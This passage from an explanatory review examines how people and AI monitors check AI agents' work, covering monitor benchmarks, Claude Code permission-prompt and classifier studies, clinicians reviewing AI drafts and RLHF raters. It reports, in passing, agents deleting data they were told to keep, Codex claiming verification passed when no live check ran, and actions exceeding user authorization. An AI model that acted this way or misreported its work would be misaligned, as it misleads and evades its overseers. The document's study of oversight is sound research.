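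- SilentSwap tests for silently changed behaviour. Each program contains five changes that contradict its document but still pass its existing tests. For example, a program that should score only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning.
- FeedbackTrace tests for decisions that users later objected to in real SWE-chat sessions. The monitor sees only the record before the objection, about 54,000 tokens on average, and must identify the decision.

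FeedbackTrace leaves out the decisions that nobody noticed, where a summary could help most. Users can object only to what they notice, and Sun and colleagues excluded sessions that contained any other decision worth raising.

### Building a graph of the work without a model

Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. A program builds the graph of an agent's session by fixed rules, in three steps:

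1. It divides the record into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph of an agent's reply is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps its original wording, an identifier and its position.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity into what the user demanded, what the agent did and what the agent replied. To do this it follows explicit links, such as the identifier that connects a tool call to its result.
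3. It groups activities into tasks, and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.

In a code repository, most pieces are single statements. The program groups them into conditions, operations and results, then links functions that call one another or share data. It also uses names in the task document to suggest which files the monitor should read first.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old sessions but keep the saved data, and the agent deletes the data. The graph can place the request, the delete command and the agent's cheerful reply side by side, even if they were thousands of words apart in the record. The monitor, not the program, judges whether the deletion was wrong.

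Fixed rules give the same result every time and can't invent evidence, but they can miss things. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a keyword search an engineer wrote for journalists checking police records. The search made review seven times faster, but it returned many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

### Scores with and without the graph

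Four of AgentMonBench's scores show most of what a summary maker needs to know. All run from 0 to 1.

- Semantic F1, for omitted requirements, is F1 with partial credit. An AI judge pairs each finding with at most one deleted requirement and gives 1 for a full match or 0.5 for a partial one.
- Localization Score, for changed behaviour, measures how closely the lines of code the monitor names overlap the lines that changed. A finding that names the wrong file or function scores 0.
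- Verification Point Alignment, for contested decisions, is 1 if the monitor identifies the same decision, the same effect and the same question for the user, and 0.5 if it identifies only part of this.
- Evidence Hit Rate, also for contested decisions, is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of the pieces of evidence in the reference answer.

The table shows six of the eight models tested. Each cell gives the score with the ordinary record or code, followed by the score with EBG.

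| Monitor | Semantic F1 | Localization Score | Verification Point Alignment | Evidence Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
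| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

EBG raised the Localization Score and the Evidence Hit Rate for all eight models. Some gains were small (a rise of 0.06 in Evidence Hit Rate means six more sessions out of 100), but chance is unlikely to explain improvement in every model. The arrangement of the activities also seems to matter. When the researchers listed the same activities without tasks or links, the Evidence Hit Rate of three models fell by 0.03 to 0.10.

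EBG helped monitors find the right place more than it helped them understand what had happened there. Sun and colleagues also scored whether monitors correctly described the changes in SilentSwap, giving full credit for all five changes, half for four and none for fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.598 both with and without EBG, although its Localization Score was 0.21 higher with EBG.

### What the scores imply for coverage

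None of these scores measures coverage directly. The failure analysis comes closer, because it counts the items that three monitors with EBG missed or described incompletely. Subtracting these from the totals gives the share that each monitor got fully right. The ranges show the verdicts of two AI judges.

| Monitor with EBG | Omitted requirements | Changed behaviour, location only | Contested decisions |
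|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22–25% | 51–56% | 34–41% |
| Kimi K3 | 45–47% | 72–73% | 35–43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40–44% | 76–78% | 34–45% |

A review summary made only from these findings would fully cover fewer than half of the omitted requirements and contested decisions. By the earlier arithmetic, a summary with such low coverage never does better than reading everything if it only halves the search time. But for a record of 54,000 tokens, a summary might cut the search time by much more than half, and a partial description could still lead the reviewer to the problem.

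Coverage in practice could be lower still, because a monitor of real work would not get the hints given in these tests. The instructions for SilentSwap told monitors that there were exactly five changes, and those for FeedbackTrace said that every session contained a decision worth raising. Longer records are also harder. Without EBG, the average Evidence Hit Rate of these three monitors fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. EBG raised the rate for the longest third to 0.53.

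More complete extraction would not prevent most of these failures. In every failure on FeedbackTrace, the text given to the monitor already contained the evidence. The same was true of 74% to 81% of the failures on omitted requirements, according to both judges. A summary could show reviewers the original request and the agent's action together, so that they can spot a conflict the monitor missed. Nobody has yet tested whether people catch more errors with EBG.

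### Missed problems and false alarms

Low precision makes a reviewer spend time dismissing false alarms, but those are at least visible. Low recall is harder to notice because nothing on the sheet shows that a problem was left out, and someone may have to undo the resulting error later.

To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 cases from each set with 50 that contained nothing worth raising. On the FeedbackTrace cases, GLM-5.3 gave an alert for 54% of real problems with EBG, up from 46% without it, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna with EBG gave an alert for 94% of real problems, but also for 84% of the harmless sessions.

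Suppose that 10% of 1,000 sessions contain a problem, that examining an alert takes one minute and that a missed problem costs 600 minutes.

| Monitor with EBG | Problems found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 54 of 100 | 144 | 27% | 463 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 of 100 | 756 | 11% | 74 hours |

Luna looks much better because each missed problem adds so much time to the total, but an alert on every session would look better still, at 17 hours. The calculation assumes that the reviewer examines the 850th alert as carefully as the first and always recognises a real problem within a minute. If reviewers dismissed about two fifths of Luna's alerts about real problems, Luna would do no better than GLM-5.3 would if reviewers heeded all of its alerts. High recall therefore helps only if there are few enough alerts for people to take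 them seriously. A reviewer who has three minutes and spends 15 seconds on each alert can examine only twelve.

Precision matters more when a summary shows support for an answer than when it lists possible problems, because a needless warning wastes time, but a line that wrongly appears to confirm a figure can lead the reviewer to accept an error. This makes HANSEL's 80% precision in choosing web pages harder to judge than its 86% recall, since an extra page might only take time to read or might reassure the reviewer without good reason.

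### Passages that reproduce the answer

A model can pick out the sentences that support an answer, but those sentences may not explain how it reached the answer. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking models which sentences their answers came from, then giving them only those sentences and asking the same question. GPT-4o gave an equivalent answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. These are old models, but the test works for any model and doesn't rely on the model's explanation of itself.

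Their own system, BLIP, keeps only selections that pass this test. Write *L*(*T*, *Q*) for the answer that model *L* gives to question *Q* when it reads text *T*. A selection of sentences *S* is verifiable if

*L*(*S*, *Q*) means the same as *L*(*T*, *Q*),

and minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer. BLIP first discards large blocks of text that seem irrelevant, then removes sentences while the answer stays the same. Its selections averaged between 3% and 12% of the text in five collections of questions. Finding them cost only slightly more than answering the question.

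The guarantee is only that the selected passage will lead the model to the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model wrongly reports a six-month revenue of 2,600 as the quarter's figure, the passage will lead it to 2,600 again. The selection might also drop the column heading that a reviewer needs, because the model could give the same answer without it. The deletion test for a review summary must therefore check whether a deletion changes the reviewer's decision, rather than the model's answer.

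The method also works poorly for some calculations. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a passage containing only the number 3 could produce the same average. Similarly, if the question is which officers a file mentions at most three times, the selection might include one mention of each officer, which doesn't show that the file mentions each of them no more than three times.

Eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages for supporting answers at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from a similarity search. They judged that BLIP showed the right amount 82% of the time. One passage mentioned an "involved officer" without making clear whether he had used force, and another included a sentence naming Amazon that people familiar with the subject didn't need. The study didn't measure how many wrong answers people caught.

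### Linking text to its source as it is written

Another approach is to link values to their source as the model writes, so that nobody has to search for the source afterwards. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which a model writes a placeholder such as "visitor.city" where a value from a table belongs. A program then replaces the placeholder with the value, "Portland", and keeps the link. A reader who points at the value sees which table entry it came from.

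For the nine-figure brief, using placeholders would prevent a model from swapping two digits while copying a figure. A placeholder can also contain a calculation, so the one for a margin could show that the model had divided net income, rather than operating income, by revenue. But the model can still choose the wrong entry or get the surrounding words wrong.

In summaries of 20 basketball games, annotators judged more than 99% of the links correct for their context. A program that searched the table for matching numbers after the text was written got only 35% to 46% right, because the same number often appears in several places.

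Sixty people then checked game summaries against the statistics. Each person saw two summaries with links and two without. With the links, people took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding errors. This may be because the researchers planted each error by replacing a reference with one to another entry whose value was close, so the link led to a real entry that matched the number in the text. To catch the error, a reader had to notice that the entry's name didn't fit the sentence.

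Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, apply a similar idea to ordinary prose. A model first selects short passages from the sources, then groups them by planned sentence and writes each sentence from its group. The passages become the citations. The researchers compared this with a method that cites whole documents.

| | Summaries, whole documents | Summaries, passages | Answers, whole documents | Answers, passages |
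|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 844 | 75 | 2,153 | 48 |
| Sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Seconds to check the support | 47 | 22 | 59 | 35 |

Judging whether a citation supports a sentence took 53% less time for summaries and 41% less for answers to questions. In summaries, however, the passages fully supported fewer sentences. About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. Showing a little of the surrounding text could recover some of the lost support without sending the reader to the whole document. The study did not test whether the faster judgements were equally accurate.

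### Showing what is missing

Links only cover what the draft says, so they can't reveal a fact that it leaves out. To find missing facts, the summary maker needs a list of what the summary should include. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that makes such a list for depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. The nine transcripts it uses average about 3,760 lines.

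A model extracts the key facts from the transcript with their page and line numbers. The system then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in an AI-written summary. The lawyer can click on a missing fact to read the testimony and decide whether to add it. If there are two summaries, the system shows which facts they share, which appear in only one and which are missing from both.

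The prototype also checks whether each citation is accurate and sufficient. In one example, a summary described a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. Farzi and colleagues didn't test the prototype with lawyers or measure whether it saved time. A model generates the list of facts that the prototype checks for, so the prototype won't flag the omission of any fact missing from that list.

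For the nine-figure brief, the list can come from the assignment instead, which requires the same nine figures whatever the draft contains. If the preparer can't find one, the summary should include where they looked, because a blank could mean either that the filing has no such line or that nobody checked. "Company C, operating income: no line found on pages 3–41" gives the reviewer a place to start, and "Company C: filing not opened" shows that the work is unfinished.

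A similar distinction changed what OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reported in one of five trials by Sun and colleagues. The task included checking that a program could connect to an online service. All four checks passed, but they had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Without a review tool, Codex reported that verification had passed. With one based on EBG, it found that the program had made no live requests and reported that the connection was still unverified.

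## What reviewers do at work: usage records, field studies and interviews

Even a complete and accurate summary can't prevent errors unless the reviewer reads it and acts on it. Experiments can't show how often that happens on an ordinary working day, when approving an output lets people get on with their own work. Usage records, field studies and interviews give a better idea, but they rarely show which approved outputs were wrong.

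### Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and can also write a plan for the whole task and ask for approval before it starts. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributed this to approval fatigue from so many requests.

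A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve 99%, which is more than users approve now.

Many Claude Code users let commands run without reviewing them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. In the search model, skipping the check is sensible if dangerous commands are rare enough, but few users can know how rare they are.

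### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To find out what people do when asked to approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

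Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

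Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, since someone who has seen 50 safe commands has good reason to expect another. People in laboratory searches also miss more targets when targets are rare. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, the two groups may also have differed from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

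Developers might be more careful with their own projects, where a bad command could destroy their work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and it reports that team and enterprise users who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This interest doesn't make the tester study wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large. An independent team could run a stronger test by choosing its own commands and observing developers on real projects.

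Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode had prevented no harm.

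### Why plans might draw more scrutiny

A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows what the work is for, while judging a shell command can require technical knowledge of what it will delete or overwrite. Users see a plan before the agent has done anything, so asking for a different one wastes little work, but refusing a command interrupts a task that seems to be going well. In the search model, a plan is quicker to check, and the user bears the loss if the agent spends an hour building the wrong thing.

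However, the rejection rates alone don't show that people check plans more carefully than commands, because plans may deserve rejection more often. An agent that misunderstands a request can write a bad plan and then carry it out with commands that are each harmless. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, reviewers who checked both equally carefully could produce these figures.

Plans are also easier to have opinions about. A user might reject a workable plan because they prefer a different software library, or as a routine way to ask for a second draft. People who ask for plans may be more careful than other users, or have harder tasks.

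Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same kinds of errors in plans and in permission prompts, then counting the errors people catch and the sound proposals they reject. Until someone does this, the 39% is evidence only that people are willing to object to a plan. That willingness is still useful, because a reviewer who approves everything can't catch errors.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

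Doctors also approve AI drafts in the middle of other work. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

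*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in place. An employer who treated an edit as proof of review would have counted those doctors as careful.

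The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But more than a fifth contained an error, a far higher rate than that of targets in most studies of rare events. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing replies themselves.

Drafts that nobody needs also take time to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of the messages received no reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 online conversations, that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the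 reply themselves.

### Three minutes with a hospital summary

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested a deadline like the one for the nine-figure brief. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a doctor and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit.

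The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and rated the ones drafted by the AI as more complete, but found more invented details in them.

William Small, who led the study, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. But trust in machines can't fully explain this result, because the residents didn't know which accounts AI had written. Fluent writing may have persuaded them, or the AI's drafts may have contained more invented details to begin with. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, add that the residents had never met these patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to notice.

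The hospital has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. The links shorten the search for a source, but most participants in the earlier experiment with web links never opened one. The hospital planned a randomised trial to measure the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them.

### What edits reveal about clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three scribes already in use and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. The failures clustered in information about allergies and medicines, invented details of the patient's identity, and telephone consultations where the scribe recorded the patient's own account as a physical examination.

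The measured failure rate depends heavily on the standard used. With the same model and evidence, changing only the AI reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected failures it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on which standard Fox and colleagues applied, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A doctor who wants to know how much time checking is worth would therefore need an error rate for the mistakes that matter to patients, which published rates may not measure.

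Doctors may not be putting most of their effort where these failures occur. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they edit the assessment and treatment plan most heavily. The findings on failures and on edits come from different studies, and doctors have good reasons to rewrite a treatment plan in their own words. Still, a review summary could put the allergies and medicines first, each beside the patient's words from the recording.

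The number of edits doesn't show whether anyone checked the output, because a careless reviewer could, in a few seconds, change as much of a draft as a careful one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content in 24 AI-drafted reports, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

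Some reviewers do catch errors. An audit of 50 AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one that described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites work in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it warns that omissions are harder to find.

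For that problem, *CARE* (2026) tested a precomputed aid that flags source sentences an AI-written medical summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, read the sources and the summaries and marked important omissions. Coverage of the omitted content was 50.4% without the flags and 79.0% with them.

The second figure counts an omission as covered if the clinician marked it or the tool displayed it. A clinician who ignored every flag would still have received credit for them, and the study did not record which flags the clinicians accepted. The result shows that the tool flagged omissions that the clinicians had missed, but not that the final summaries were more complete.

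According to *From authoring to editing*, larger studies of AI scribes mostly measure how long doctors spend on notes and how burdened they feel, and don't establish whether doctors catch the errors either.

### The Cigna claim reviews

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that doctors at the US health insurer rejected claims without opening patients' files. An automated process called PxDx identified the claims to reject. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The reported average for this formal review was 1.2 seconds per claim.

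Doctors could reject many claims at once, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim isn't the time they spent reading each one. But an average that low means their approval added almost nothing to the software's decision. A false acceptance here meant that a doctor approved a wrongful refusal to pay, and the patient bore the loss.

Another former Cigna doctor, Debby Day, said that Cigna tracked her time and that her bosses told her to work faster on the cases she did examine. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that nurses prepared the files and that Day found some with the wrong name, body part or disease. In a newborn's case, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. A reviewer who relied on that file would have had no reason to question it, but Day corrected it, which prevented an almost certain denial.

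Patients sued over PxDx in 2023. In *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna 2025.05.23 JOINT SCHEDULING REPORT* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

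The two sides in the Cigna lawsuit were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with those in a similar case in Connecticut, according to *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

### How developers supervise agents

Interviews can reveal what people think they are checking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so their habits may not suit an agent that works for a day.

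The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could delete, wrote standing instructions, divided large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, and worked out a plan with it. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code himself when the agent kept misinterpreting his instructions. Few watched the agent work. One developer found it easier to stop an agent that had gone wrong, rewrite the request and start again than to correct the agent partway through.

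Reviewing the finished code was harder. The developers hadn't written it, so they understood it less well, and each request for a correction could change other parts that they had already read. Some still checked every line of important software, but many relied on shortcuts:

- They treated a sensible plan as evidence of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
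- They skimmed the agent's outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature written in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said "they looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

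Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read. That is plausible, and a shortcut can be worthwhile if it catches most serious errors, but interviews can't measure how many errors each one lets through. The first two shortcuts resemble mistakes people made in the agent experiments, where a reasonable process and a passed check both encouraged them to accept wrong answers.

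### Plans, test logs and recordings

Coding products now prepare material that reviewers can use for these shortcuts. Claude Code presents plans for approval, OpenAI's Codex can cite its terminal logs and test results, and Google's Antigravity can include screenshots and recordings of the agent using a browser.

A plan shows what the agent intended to do, and it can prevent a misunderstanding before work begins. But reviewers need evidence of what happened to approve the finished work, and the agent's own closing report is a poor substitute for that evidence.

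A test log is evidence that particular tests ran and passed. Several of the interviewed developers recognised that its value depends on the tests. One said that developers could ignore the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, but then people would have to review the tests as carefully as they would the code. If the agent wrote the tests, a misunderstanding of the task could appear in both the code and the tests.

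A recording shows that a feature worked once, with one set of inputs. It is easy to understand, but a two-minute recording would take up most of a three-minute review. A short review sheet could combine the plan, the log and the recording. It would place each planned step beside the log line or moment in the recording that shows its result, and list any action that was not in the plan. None of the studies here tested such a sheet.

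### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make their human supervisors worse at supervising. When an agent does most of the work, people get less practice at the task and know less about its current state. They then have to take over in the rare, difficult cases they are least prepared for. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

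Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers lose attention over hours and skill over months or years. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with a loss of attention, although the testers may also have learned to expect safe commands. It doesn't show whether they lost any lasting skill. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting effects comes from self-reports and from a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people review. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare their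 ability to find planted errors with that of people who kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that they won't solve the problem on their own, because tools can't give a tired reviewer a break or teach someone an unfamiliar subject. They recommend limiting session length, having reviewers practice regularly without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit personally when an output passes.

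Researchers also propose watching for signs of weak review, such as approvals that become faster while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who request no extra evidence when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer records review time can leave the page open while doing something else. Tests with planted errors are harder to pass without checking the output.

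### Passing routine checks to software

If people miss most dangerous commands, software could handle the routine checks so that people see fewer cases. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real ones in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of those that went too far. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could easily be from about 9% to 30%.

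Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that these rates apply.

| Arrangement | Actions a person sees | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides everything and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions | 10,000 | 86 |
| A careful person decides everything and catches 95% | 10,000 | 5 |
| The classifier decides everything | 0 | 17 |
| A person decides what the classifier flags and catches half | about 123 | about 59 |

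The classifier does much better than the testers did, but worse than the careful person. About two thirds of the 123 actions it flags for the reviewer would be dangerous, instead of one in a hundred without it, and the reviewer would have time to look at each one.

Asking a person to decide the flagged cases, instead of blocking them all, can only increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. The benefit is that the person can approve the 40 or so safe actions that the classifier blocked by mistake. Auto mode usually has the agent look for a safer method instead, and it prompts the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

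The classifier's failures suggest that users' time is better spent confirming what they authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting a shared history of changes. The user can settle that in seconds if a prompt shows the original request beside the planned action and its consequences.

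Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the company added those explanations and the results of the agent's tool calls, the classifier performed worse on the excessive actions. People might also do better if the prompt left out the agent's argument for going ahead.

Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks, but for properties that don't require judgement. Deciding whether a vague request authorises a deletion takes judgement, so they and Anthropic would probably disagree about which checks to automate. When software handles most cases, people also get less practice for the remaining ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

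### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems for hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

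These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

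Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. A company could train its reviewers and give them a button to reject any output, yet still allow them too little time to find problems in it.

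## Training experiments with human judges who have little time

Reviewers' judgements can also become training data, which can create the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

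RLHF therefore rewards answers that raters accept, even when those answers are wrong. Suppose a model can give two wrong answers to a question, and raters with three minutes accept the first 40% of the time and the second 65%. Training will favour the second, even over a right answer that raters accept only 60% of the time because it is hard to check. Better aids for raters could reduce this problem, and OpenAI tested several from 2021 onwards.

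### Quotations that save raters a search

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could quote a passage from a page, and a program accepted the quotation only if its words appeared on that page. Raters compared two answers, each with its quotations. They judged whether reliable quotations or common knowledge supported each claim, so they didn't have to search the web themselves. A comparison still took about ten minutes, and pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time.

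In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best version's answers to those of people using the same browser. But the model chose which passages the raters saw. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking passages that raters find convincing, even if those passages don't represent the evidence fairly. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that the model looked for evidence against its answer.

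Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative. Links later had the same effect on answers from the fictional AI Theta. They suggested training models to find evidence for and against each claim, which is similar to the two-sided arguments that Si and colleagues later tested.

### Judging a book from summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided each book into about 200 pieces so that raters would not have to read a whole novel to judge one summary, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. A model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At every level, raters compared the new summary only with the text the model had received, so they judged the summary of a whole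 book by reading a few shorter summaries.

The researchers tested the method on 40 popular books that people had read in full. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because errors at each level carried over to the next.

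In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level would see the marriage proposal in the material supplied for checking, and would have no reason to reject a summary that repeated it. The method can also miss a theme that develops through details that are each too minor to appear in the summary of their chapter.

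Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the book when the lower summaries were confusing. One obstacle was that their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, but current models can read a whole novel. A review summary built from an agent's own summaries of its steps has the same problem when those summaries are confusing, so each statement in it should link to the original record.

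### Critiques written by AI

Another kind of aid points out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries. Raters who saw the critiques reported more flaws and gave lower ratings, but took only slightly longer. Reports of minor flaws increased most, but reports of major and critical flaws increased too. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), larger models were better at criticising their own work.

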